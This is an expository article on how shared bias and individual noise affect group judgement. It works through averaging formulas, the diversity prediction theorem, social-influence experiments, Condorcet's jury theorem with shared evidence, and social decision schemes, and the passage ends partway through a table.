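# Shared bias and individual noise in group decisions

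## Two ways a group can misunderstand a problem

A group of able and cooperative people, such as a jury, a board of directors or a design team, can still choose badly. One common reason is that its members misunderstand the problem. They may all misunderstand it in the same way, which researchers call group-level bias, or each in a different way, which researchers call within-group noise. A group can have both at once.

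A wrong belief feels the same to the member who holds it whether or not the rest of the group shares it. When the group meets, colleagues will often dispute a mistake that only one member has made, but nobody will dispute one they all share.

### A phone for a new market

Suppose five people in a trading company must design a cell phone for a country where the firm has never sold one. They face ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a physical keypad, a large screen or a long-life battery. Each set of ten answers is one design, or one idea, so the team has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ideas to choose from. All five want the design that would sell the most phones, but none of them knows how many any design would sell. They discuss the choice at one table where everyone hears everyone else, which makes them a fully connected group.

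All five have read the same market survey, which covered only office workers in the capital. Those workers cared a lot about a thin case and very little about the battery, but most buyers in the country live with frequent power cuts and want a phone that runs for days. Someone at the meeting proposes a thin phone with a small battery, the others improve the design, and within an hour all five support it. The phone sells poorly. Adding a sixth colleague who had read the same survey, or talking for another hour, would not have helped.

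Without the survey, the same five people rely on their own impressions. The engineer spent years on cameras and overrates them. The sales manager remembers one large customer who hated touchscreens. The accountant thinks buyers will refuse anything but the cheapest model, and the designer has never thought much about batteries. The fifth member once lived in the country and is right about the battery but wrong about the keypad. For most features, at least one member is right. The meeting goes slowly because someone objects to every proposal, and when time runs out the team is still considering three designs. It picks the one with slightly more support than the others, and that phone sells poorly too.

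The case resembles a task in *Studying Collective Human Decision Making and Creativity with Evolutionary Computation* (Sayama and Dionne, 2014). Fifty students, working in groups of three or four, were asked to find a name for an Asian cell phone that would appeal to American customers.

### Bias and noise

Bias is the error that a set of judgements has in common, and noise is the scatter among them. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade. Each team shares one rifle, and each person fires one shot. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and an onlooker can guess at a single cause, such as a bent gunsight. A noisy team's shots land all around the bull's-eye, with no obvious single cause.

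The same distinction applies to numerical forecasts. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of the error. Suppose a phone would sell 100,000 units in its first year and each of the five team members forecasts the figure. Forecasts of 138,000, 139,000, 140,000, 141,000 and 142,000 are biased, with an average error of 40,000, but have little noise. Forecasts of 60,000, 85,000, 105,000, 115,000 and 135,000 average exactly 100,000, so they have no bias, but they are noisy and every one is wrong.

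In Sayama and Dionne's computer simulations of group discussion, group-level bias, written β, is a distortion that the whole group shares. The program randomly raises the values of some ideas and lowers those of others, then gives every simulated member the same distorted values as a starting point. This bias has no direction, whereas in ordinary speech "bias" suggests a push in a definite direction, such as towards optimism.

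An experiment with people suggests that this distinction is the right one. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) had 600 people in groups of four estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Participants saw a thermometer that was always correct, though they had been warned it might not be. From the second round on, they also saw one another's previous estimates. In some groups, the experimenters added a random error of up to five units to those estimates separately for each reader. In others, they added an error of the same size once, before anyone saw the estimate, so several people read the same wrong number.

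The team then counted the participants whose estimates, averaged over the rounds, were within five units of their peers' but at least five units from the truth. There were 6 among 204 (2.9 percent) when each reader received separate errors, 15 among 200 (7.5 percent) when readers received the same error, and 8 among 196 (4.1 percent) when the messages were undistorted. Salahshour and colleagues call agreement on a wrong value "consensus on error". The counts are small, and the errors were in the messages, whereas within-group noise is in the members' own judgement. Still, the random errors were equally large in both distorted conditions, and more participants agreed on a wrong value when several people received the same error.

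### What counts as the right answer

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, define bias as a systematic departure from a standard of judgement, as distinct from unsystematic random error. The standard may come from logic, probability theory or convention. For example, rules of evidence forbid jurors to consider a defendant's looks. A jury that treats attractive defendants more leniently is biased by that standard, even if one prefers a different standard.

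Noise seems easier to detect than bias because detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues describe looking at the back of a shooting target, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. A viewer can see which teams scattered their shots, but not which tight cluster is on the mark. Similarly, a hospital can measure how much its doctors disagree about a patient without knowing what the patient has.

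Measurable scatter is not always error, though. In the McKinsey interview, Olivier Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability. When two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, the difference counts as noise because at least one of them must be wrong. Two diners who order different dishes have made no mistake. So noise, too, presupposes that a right answer exists, even if nobody knows what it is. The economist John Kay singles out this assumption in his *Book Review* (2021), writing that in the world of the shooting-range metaphor, there are bullseyes waiting to be hit and decision problems have correct answers.

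The phone team's target is sales in the whole country. If the firm had wanted to sell only to office workers in the capital, the survey would have been an excellent guide and the thin phone a good decision. Whether the five beliefs are biased or accurate therefore depends on the firm's goal.

Researchers decide what counts as correct in different ways. In a simulation, the programmer assigns every idea a true value, so the standard is exact. Sayama and Dionne had the students in the class rank the phone names, which makes the taste of one classroom the standard. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces and treated the averaged views of three army captains as accurate. The captains' views were similar but not identical, with an average similarity score of 0.71 on equipment and procedures and 0.59 on how team members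 should work together. An error that researchers find in a real team may therefore be a distance from informed opinion, which is a weaker standard than the truth.

### Shared models, decision quality and convergence

Lim and Klein studied mental models, the organised pictures people have of how things work and use to explain and predict them. A team has a shared model to the extent that its members' pictures are alike. Psychologists measure two properties of such models separately. *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, by Resick, Murase and colleagues, defines similarity as the extent to which members picture their situation and goals in the same way, and quality, which other researchers call accuracy, as the extent to which those pictures adequately represent the situation and goals. Lim and Klein quote a warning from an earlier study by Mathieu and colleagues that "similarity does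 not equal quality". The members of the phone team with the survey had very similar but poor models.

A shared model can also be accurate but too narrow. *The effects of mental model formation on group decision making* (Sayama, Farrell and Dionne, 2011) describes an early simulation in which group members learned about one another's views from the history of the discussion. Members with more memory reached consensus more easily, but it was superficial. They quickly agreed on where the good solutions lay, and their shared model never expanded beyond that part of the problem.

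The later simulations make these notions exact with three sets of values:

- The true utility function gives the real value of every idea, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the phone case it would be the actual sales of all 1,024 designs, rescaled. No member can see it.
- The master utility function is the group's common picture of those values. It equals the true one when β is zero and drifts away from it as β grows. The survey played this part for the phone team.
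- An individual utility function is one member's own picture. The program makes it by adding random noise to the master function, separately for each member.

The amount of that noise is ν. If ν is 0.2 and the master function values an idea at 0.6, a member may value it anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. In *Diversity and Social Network Structure in Collective Decision Making*, Dionne, Sayama and Yammarino (2013) use the same three functions in a revised model and write ξ for Sayama and Dionne's ν. Both papers continue Binghamton University's research project *Evolutionary Perspective on Collective Decision Making*, which ran from 2008 to 2012. They circulated as preprints before journals published them, in 2015 and 2019.

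Two measures describe how a simulated discussion turns out. Decision quality is the true utility of the idea with the most support at the end. Convergence is how far the group has settled on one idea, from 0 when support is spread evenly over every possible idea to 1 when only one idea is left. Dionne and colleagues want both because a group that cannot produce a decision has probably failed at its task, while a group that agrees on a poor decision may do just as much damage.

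In simulated groups of five members who all heard one another, shared bias lowered decision quality but did not change convergence, while individual noise lowered both. At the highest levels of either bias or noise, quality fell to about 0.5, the level a group could reach by generating ideas at random.

### Misjudging a goal and having a different one

All five people in the phone case wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that the engineer argues for an expensive camera because her department builds camera modules and would get the contract, and that the sales manager wants a costly phone because his commission depends on the price. Both may understand the market well, but they disagree with the others about what the decision should achieve. The discussion still looks much the same, with people pushing their favourites and finding fault with the other options.

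New information would distinguish the two situations. If reliable sales figures arrived halfway through the meeting, an engineer who had merely overrated cameras would drop the idea, while one who wanted the contract would keep arguing for it.

The simulations do not distinguish a mistaken belief about a common goal from a correct view of a private interest. Each simulated member scores ideas by its own utility function, supports ideas that score well and criticises ideas that score badly. A gap between that function and the master function could represent either, and the program would run identically. Both interpretations appear in the papers. Dionne and colleagues describe the noise as an individual's misunderstanding of the problem, but later in the same paper discuss it as conflict within the group. Sayama and Dionne attribute the poor decisions of their most heterogeneous groups to "conflicts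 of interest" among the members.

In some institutions, differences in values also count as errors. *Noise* reports a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. The book attributes part of this variation to the judges' own values, preferences and tastes, but still counts it as noise because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. A court owes everyone the same standard, but a team of five people with five legitimate interests has no such obligation.

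Members who picture the problem differently converge less firmly on one idea, whether they differ in their beliefs or their goals. The finding about quality, however, means something different in each case. If the members share a goal, a low true utility is a loss to all of them, and better information would help. If their goals differ, the true utility function represents someone else's goal, perhaps that of the firm's owners, and a design that scores badly on it may still be a reasonable bargain among the five people who made it.

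## Averaging estimates: which errors cancel

Suppose the phone team has settled on a design and now has to forecast its first-year sales. Each of the five writes down a number without talking to the others, and the team leader averages them. Averaging only works with numbers. For a choice between options, the nearest equivalent is a majority vote, which treats shared errors differently. A few lines of algebra show how averaging affects bias and noise.

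Averaging owes much of its reputation to Francis Galton's 1907 account of a county fair where visitors guessed the weight of an ox, retold in *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (Laan, Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2017). The guesses ran from under 900 pounds to over 1,500. Their average was 1,198 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197. The visitors' errors must have been almost pure noise, with the high guesses offsetting the low ones. Averaging does not guarantee that errors will cancel this way. If the ox had looked 100 pounds heavier than it was to everybody, the average would have been about 100 pounds too high, however many people had guessed.

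### The expected error of an average

Let θ be the true value, N the number of members and xᵢ the estimate of member i. Each estimate is the truth plus two errors:

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

Here b is the bias, the error all members share, and eᵢ is the private error of member i. Private errors average zero, and their variance, or average squared size, is σ². The parameters b and σ correspond loosely to β and ν in the simulations, where errors distort the values of many ideas rather than a single number.

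The average of the N estimates is θ + b + ē, where ē is the average of the private errors. Its squared error is

(b + ē)² = b² + 2bē + ē²

Now imagine many repetitions in which b stays the same and the private errors come out differently each time. The middle term averages to zero because ē does. The last term averages to σ²/N, provided that the private errors are independent, meaning that one member's error carries no information about another's. So

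expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/N

For a single member (N = 1), the expected squared error is b² + σ². Adding members shrinks the noise term towards zero but does not change the bias term, b².

Suppose two teams have equally accurate members, each with an expected squared error of 25. The first team has a smaller shared bias and more individual noise (b = 3, σ = 4) than the second (b = 4, σ = 3).

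| Members averaged | Noisier team (b = 3, σ = 4) | More biased team (b = 4, σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 16.45 |
| No limit | 9 | 16 |

Individual members of the two teams are equally accurate on average, but averaging five estimates halves the noisier team's squared error and cuts the more biased team's by less than a third. Adding fifteen people to the biased team's five lowers its squared error by only 1.35. A better survey that cut the shared error from 4 to 2 would lower the squared error of the original five from 17.8 to 5.8.

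Giving some members more weight than others does not remove a shared error either, because the weights in an average add up to one, so an error that everyone shares equally passes through unchanged. Weights matter when members have different biases, because one member's bias can then offset another's. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026) covers that case. Given each member's bias and the network of influence, it looks for how readily each member should yield to the others to minimize the squared bias of the group's average.

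### Correlated private errors

Keeping people apart does not make their opinions independent. Laan and colleagues point out that people who have never met still share much of their culture and all of their evolutionary history, so their opinions are likely to be correlated.

Let ρ be the correlation between the private errors of any two members. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. The square of ē is the sum of all the products eᵢeⱼ, divided by N². In N of those products a member is paired with itself, and the expected value is σ². In the other N(N−1) it is ρσ². Adding these up and dividing by N² gives σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N], and therefore

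expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. When ρ = 1, five members do no better than one. If the noisier team has ρ = 0.25, the error of its five-member average is 15.4 instead of 12.2, and adding more members cannot bring it below 13. The average of an infinitely large group with correlation ρ has as much noise as the average of 1/ρ independent members, or four in this case.

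The same arithmetic applies to the thermometer experiment. Salahshour and colleagues show that in a group of N, errors common to all readers add N − 1 times as much variance to the average signal the group receives as separate errors of the same size do. In their groups of four, that is three times as much.

### One problem or many

On this one phone, the survey's error is a fixed amount that all five members share, so it belongs in b. Suppose instead that the firm enters forty countries, with a new survey in each, and that the surveys exaggerate demand in half of them and understate it in the other half. Across the forty forecasts, the members would show no bias, since each would be too high about as often as too low. But they would be too high in the same countries, so the shared distortion would appear as correlation between their errors.

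Both descriptions give the same result. Suppose the survey's error is +3 in half the countries and −3 in the rest, and members' private errors have σ = 4. Each member's errors then average zero and have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25. Any two members share the survey's error, which contributes 9 of the 25, so ρ = 9/25 = 0.36. For five members, the correlated formula with b = 0 and a total variance of 25 gives 25 × [0.36 + 0.64/5] = 12.2, as in the table.

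Laan and colleagues describe schoolchildren who learned from the same textbook which mushrooms are safe to eat. Asking a few of them shows what the whole class thinks. If the book is wrong about one species, the class is biased about that species. If the test covers a hundred species, and the book lists some poisonous ones as safe and some safe ones as poisonous, the children's mistakes are correlated.

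As in the textbook account, the simulated β is a bias on any one idea and appears as correlation between the members' errors across all 1,024 ideas.

An error that tends to go in the same direction can be corrected. Laan and colleagues describe a study by Whalen and Yeung in which crowds consistently underestimated films' box-office takings, apparently by more for the biggest hits. Raising the crowd's forecasts made them considerably more accurate, even for films not used to calculate the correction. In *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, Steyvers and Miller report that researchers have made similar corrections for individual forecasters with a track record, and stress that ordinary averaging cannot remove a systematic bias. Forty surveys that err in unpredictable directions cannot be corrected this way.

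### The diversity identity

There is a second formula, which needs no probabilities at all:

collective error = average individual error − diversity of estimates

Collective error equals average individual error minus diversity, a result Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem in *The Difference* (2007). Collective error is the squared error of the group's average, and average individual error is the mean of the members' squared errors. Diversity is the variance of the estimates around their own average, which does not depend on the true value.

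To prove it, write x̄ for the average estimate and split each member's error in two:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)

We square both sides and average over the members. The squares of the two brackets give the diversity and the collective error. The cross term is zero because it has the average of xᵢ − x̄ as a factor, and deviations from an average always cancel. This leaves average individual error = diversity + collective error.

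The two sets of phone forecasts from the first section are an example. True sales were 100, counting in thousands of phones. The noisy forecasts (60, 85, 105, 115 and 135) have an average individual error of 660 and a diversity of 660, so their collective error is zero. The biased forecasts (138 to 142) have an average individual error of 1,602 and a diversity of 2, so their collective error is 1,600.

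Since diversity is never negative, the average can never have a larger squared error than its members have on average. This holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't prove, as people sometimes think, that groups are wise or that they should seek disagreement. More diversity doesn't necessarily make a group more accurate either, because average individual error can rise with it. If the biased forecasts are spread out to 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180, diversity rises from 2 to 800, but average individual error rises from 1,602 to 2,400, and the collective error is still 1,600.

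The guarantee also depends on how errors are scored. It extends to any convex penalty, meaning one where each further unit of error adds at least as much as the last, but Laan and colleagues argue that real penalties are often not convex. Suppose the firm pays a bonus for any forecast within 10 percent of the truth and nothing otherwise. If sales are 100,000 and two members forecast 100,000 and 150,000, one of them earns the bonus. Their average, 125,000, earns nothing, so picking one of the two forecasts at random would be better.

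### Biased crowds that beat their members

The average of a group's estimates can be more accurate than the people who made them and still be badly wrong. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) allows for this by defining a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements, with the weights fixed in advance, has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of one member drawn at random. Some members can be more likely to be drawn than others, so the crowd can also be compared with a leader who usually, but not always, picks the best forecaster.

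Their general condition allows every member a different bias and a different variance. When members are alike and count equally, it reduces to a comparison of b² + σ² for one member with b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N] for the crowd. The difference is

σ²(1−ρ)(1−1/N)

Bias does not affect the gain from averaging, because it adds the same amount to the error of a single member and of the crowd. Any crowd gains from averaging if its members have some private noise that is not perfectly correlated. With independent errors, the five members of the noisier team gain 12.8 by averaging, and those of the more biased team gain 7.2.

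In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans wager more than $20,000 on American football games over a season. The fans bet against point spreads, so a bet on the favourite paid only if the favourite won by more than a stated margin. The researchers used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The crowd still predicted favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew this, and the bias grew as the season went on. When the crowd instead estimated the point difference, its predictions were unbiased and better.

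Simmons and colleagues presented this as evidence against the wisdom of crowds. Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed the data and confirmed that the betting information had made individuals more biased, but also found that the crowd did better than individuals in every condition. The crowd was therefore wise by their definition, though not very accurate. A fan who had to copy either the crowd or a randomly chosen bettor should have copied the crowd, though a fan who wanted to make money had reason to distrust both.

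They also found that crowds are wisest when members' judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one member tends to be too high when another is too low. Most accounts instead treat independence as the ideal. They compare such a crowd to a financial portfolio in which some assets do well when others do badly. A newcomer who errs differently from everyone else can therefore improve the group's estimate more than a more skilled one who repeats what the group already thinks.

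A negative ρ makes the bracket in the formula smaller than 1/N. The bracket reaches zero when ρ = −1/(N−1), which is −0.25 for five members. The noisier team's expected error would then be 9, which independent members only approach as their number grows without limit. The average correlation cannot be lower than −1/(N−1), and this limit rises quickly toward zero as the group grows. For 101 members it is −0.01, so strong negative correlation is possible only in small groups.

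Even so, according to the full paper, *When is a crowd wise?*, a rule for choosing one judge beats a simple average only if it picks a highly skilled judge nearly every time.

### Seeing other people's estimates

So far, group members have not known one another's estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when they do. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich for twelve sessions of twelve people. Each student gave five estimates in a row for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in Switzerland in 2006. For two questions the students learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the average of the previous round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates from all previous rounds. They could not talk to each other, and they earned money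 for estimates within 40 percent of the truth, with more for closer ones.

The first estimates were heavily skewed, with many low guesses and a few enormous ones. The true number of murders was 198, and the average guess was 838. Across all questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3 percent of cases. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale. It gave 174 murders and was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 77.1 percent of cases. How much of a crowd's error counts as bias thus depends on the scale used for averaging.

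When students saw the others' estimates, their own became much less diverse. Collective error hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. But the truth tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored its position from 6, when it lay between the two middle estimates of the twelve, down to 0, when it lay outside all of them. The score was about one point lower when students had seen the others' answers. The students nevertheless became more confident.

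The title overstates the accuracy results, since the groups' averages did not get worse. Farrell (2011) replied in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that the individual estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) did not dispute this in *Reply to Farrell*, because the diversity identity implies that if collective error stays constant and diversity falls, average individual error must fall by the same amount. The advantage of asking the whole crowd instead of one member did shrink. Rauhut and colleagues still worry that an outsider who consults such a group will see varied answers and high confidence and assume that the truth lies somewhere in between, although influence has often left it at the edge of the range. They call this "collective tunnel vision".

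Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, explained the small change in collective error with a model in which each simulated person drifts towards the group's average but keeps some of their original opinion. The drift doesn't change the plain average. It raises the geometric mean, because in a skewed group the plain average is higher than most people's guesses, so most people move up towards it. Influence therefore makes a group more accurate if it starts well below the truth and less accurate if it starts above, while a group that starts only slightly below can overshoot. In the Zürich experiment, the geometric means of the first estimates were too low on all six questions, by 12 to 55 percent.

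*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) tested whether people estimate better when they can explain their answers to one another. Groups of eight to ten students answered 16 questions, chatting online for 90 seconds between a first and a second estimate. Some groups were paid for individual accuracy and others for the accuracy of the group's median. Under both payment rules the second estimates were significantly better on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. The estimates also converged on at least 13 questions. Farrell's point applies here too, because the accuracy scores are medians of individual errors, which usually shrink when members move towards one another, even if the group's average doesn't change.

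The identity also implies, as *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) explains, that contact between members makes the group's average more accurate only if it reduces average individual error by more than it reduces diversity. In experiments, contact has improved some groups' averages but not others'. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that groups were more likely to improve after contact when their first estimates were skewed, with a few very large ones. Those few guesses can dominate an average that weights everyone equally. Contact gives some members more influence than others, and the people who gain influence are seldom the ones who made the very large guesses.

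When the first estimates are symmetrical, unequal influence makes the average less accurate. If one member of the noisier team has half the weight and the other four have an eighth each, the noise term rises from 3.2 to 5. When a group starts out biased, contact between members pulls their estimates closer together around the wrong value, as Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) observe in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. They suggest averaging only the estimates of the people who change their minds least after seeing the others' numbers, on the assumption that better-informed members are harder to move. Laan and colleagues report that the result is often more accurate than the average of the whole crowd.

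### Estimates that discussion creates

All the formulas above assume that the group's answer is some average of the members' first estimates, but a group that talks can also discard those estimates and work out a new one. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the height of the Eiffel Tower. Four people who guess 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres could average their guesses and get 400. They could also reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys at 3.5 metres each, which gives 350, only 26 metres too high.

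In their first study, 500 people in groups of four discussed general-knowledge questions in a chatroom and tried to agree on an answer. The agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on the study's normalised scale, against 1.18 for the averages of the same groups' first estimates. Groups that broke the problem into parts tended to have smaller errors and groups that pooled their numbers larger ones, though both correlations were weak (−0.20 and 0.16). A second study with 240 people provided causal evidence, because groups told to break the problem down did better than groups told to combine their first guesses. Fresh reasoning can remove some of the shared bias b, which averaging cannot, but b can persist if everyone in the group reasons from the same false belief, such as that a storey is six metres high.

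Language models allow a closer comparison with the formula. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies estimate the number of disks in a jar in 14 photographs. The squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.230 for a single model, 0.195 for the average of three and 0.164 for the answer the three agreed on after discussion. By the correlated formula, the drop from 0.230 to 0.195 implies that averaging any number of similar models would leave an error of about 0.178, so roughly three-quarters of a single model's error was common to all of them. The error after discussion was slightly lower than 0.178, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.019 in the measured errors. Showing the models one another's numbers without discussion also helped, but less. Discussion did not help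 groups of copies of a single model.

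## Voting and discussion rules: when groups amplify a shared error

Averaging leaves a shared error unchanged, but voting can enlarge it. If most members of a group lean towards the worse of two options, a majority vote picks that option more often than a single member would, and this difference grows with group size. Other ways of reaching a decision shrink a shared error or leave it unchanged.

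### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known result about majority voting in 1785. Suppose the phone team must choose between a thick phone with a large battery and a thin phone with a small one, and the thick phone would sell better. Condorcet's theorem rests on two assumptions about the voters:

- Competence: every member has the same probability p of voting for the right option, and p is greater than one half.
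- Independence: whether one member votes correctly carries no information about whether another does.

If both hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. Among five members, a correct majority means three, four or five correct votes, so

probability of a correct majority = 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

The coefficients 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or which four members are right. With p = 0.74, the three terms are 0.274, 0.390 and 0.222, so the majority is right with probability 0.886.

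In a very large group, the share of correct votes settles close to p, so a p even slightly above one half produces a correct majority. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right with probability 0.51. Their majority would be wrong in roughly one in eight billion decisions. Since no real electorate is that reliable, they conclude that one of the assumptions must be false, and they think it is independence.

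A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but other things can influence all of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them communicate. If the banks' balance sheets look much healthier than they are, most of the economists will miss the recession. They may also all rely on the same mistaken theory, or all have headaches from the same weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sorts these common causes into shared evidence, shared influences on how people think, and shared conditions such as noise or heat.

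### When every juror sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004) analyze shared evidence in detail in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Real jurors all hear the same testimony, and the rules of evidence usually forbid them to use anything else, so an extra juror adds another interpretation of the evidence but no new evidence. Condorcet's assumptions would suit a jury in which each member had inspected the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate clue.

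The evidence itself may mislead, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List call evidence misleading if even an ideal observer, who interprets it as well as possible, would reach the wrong verdict. They treat a juror as competent if he or she agrees with the ideal observer more than half the time, and assume that jurors' votes are independent once the evidence is fixed.

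Suppose the evidence misleads with probability 0.1, and each member reads it correctly with probability 0.8. A member can be right by correctly reading good evidence (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Individual accuracy is therefore 0.74, as in the example with independent votes. By the five-member formula with p = 0.8, a majority reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.942. The majority verdict is then right with probability

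0.9 × 0.942 + 0.1 × 0.058 = 0.854

The gap between the two cases widens as the group grows:

| Members voting | Independent votes | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.817 |
| 5 | 0.886 | 0.854 |
| 11 | 0.959 | 0.891 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.9 |

As a group with shared evidence grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A majority vote filters out noise in how members read the evidence, but not errors in the evidence itself. Better evidence can therefore improve accuracy more than extra members can. If the probability of misleading evidence fell from 0.1 to 0.05, five members would be right with probability 0.898, almost the 0.9 that an unlimited number could reach with the old evidence.

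The shared evidence also makes the members' votes correlated. For someone who knows the truth, one wrong vote suggests that the evidence is misleading, which raises the probability that the next member is wrong from 0.26 to 0.38. After ten wrong votes in a row, the evidence is almost certainly misleading, and the eleventh member will be wrong with probability 0.8.

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and all five jurors vote to convict. If their votes were independent, the probability of guilt would be 99.5 percent, but with shared evidence it is only 89.9 percent. More guilty votes based on the same evidence could never raise it above 90 percent. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if the law sets a high enough threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, a unanimous jury of any size may be unable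 to reach it.

### Fallible groups that still beat their members

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but these assumptions are hard to justify together. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, separates the probability of being right on one particular case from that of being right on a case drawn from many. On one case, with the evidence and everything else the voters share held fixed, their votes are independent. But nobody can know whether each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, because the evidence may be misleading. An innocent defendant may have confessed, for example, to protect the real murderer. Over many cases, judges are presumably right more often than not, but their votes are correlated, since a confusing case tends to confuse them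 all.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem avoids the conflict. They assume independence only within each problem, and let p vary from one problem to the next. A problem is easy if p is above one half and difficult if it is below. They also assume that p is the same for all members and lies above one half by any given amount at least as often as it lies below by that amount. For example, p must be 0.8 at least as often as 0.2. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority, taken over all problems, never falls as the group grows, and it approaches

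probability that the problem is easy + ½ × probability that p is exactly one half

If 80 percent of problems are easy and the rest difficult, the limit is 0.8. For the jury with shared evidence, p is 0.8 when the evidence is good and 0.2 when it misleads. Nine-tenths of its problems are easy, so the limit is 0.9.

Without the second assumption, large groups can do worse than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right with probability 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half. Each voter is right 74 percent of the time overall, and a majority of five does no better. In a group of about a thousand, the majority is usually wrong on the difficult problems, because each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on them. The majority is then right only about 63 percent of the time overall, and this figure approaches 50 percent as the group grows.

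The guarantee also fails if new members are less competent than existing ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a larger group can outvote more individual errors, but less competent members lower its average competence, and either effect can be stronger.

Condorcet's theorem makes discussion before a vote seem pointless or even harmful, because a large crowd is almost certain to be right without it, and talking might destroy the independence of the votes. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, discussion and education can help by turning difficult problems into easy ones. If the member of the phone team who once lived in the country explains the power cuts, the others may stop leaning towards the thin phone. Whether the explanation convinces the other four or they simply outvote that member depends on how the group moves from its first opinions to a decision.

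### From first opinions to a group choice

Kerr and colleagues describe that step with a model the psychologist James Davis published in 1973. The model centers on a table called a social decision scheme, with one row for every way a group's first opinions can split and one column for every option. Each entry is the probability that a group starting with that split ends up choosing that option. With two options, the table has six rows for a group of five and thirteen for a twelve-person jury.

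The scheme covers everything that happens between members' initial preferences and the group's decision, including persuasion, conformity, fatigue and compromise. It need not be a formal voting rule, so a group that talks until everyone agrees may follow a majority scheme without counting votes.

To predict what groups will choose, one works out how often randomly composed groups start with each split, multiplies that by the entry in the scheme, and adds up the results. If a proportion p of individuals favour an option, the probability that exactly k of N members favour it is

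[N! / (k!(N−k)!)] × pᵏ(1−p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Kerr and colleagues concentrate on four types of scheme:

- In a proportional scheme, an option's chance equals its share of the first opinions. A group that adopted the view of one randomly chosen member would behave this way.
- In a majority scheme, the option with more than half of the first opinions wins.
- In an equiprobability scheme, every option that at least one member supports has the same chance.
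- In an asymmetric scheme, one option wins with less support than the other would need. The extreme case is "truth wins", in which one supporter of the correct option is enough.

Suppose that, because of the survey, 60 percent of the company's staff favour the thin phone, and that the team consists of five of them picked at random. The table lists the probability that the team chooses the thin phone:

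| First split (thin : thick) | Chance of this split | Proportional | Majority | Equiprobability | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 0 | 0.078 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.259 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 : 2 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 : 3 | 0.230 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.077 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
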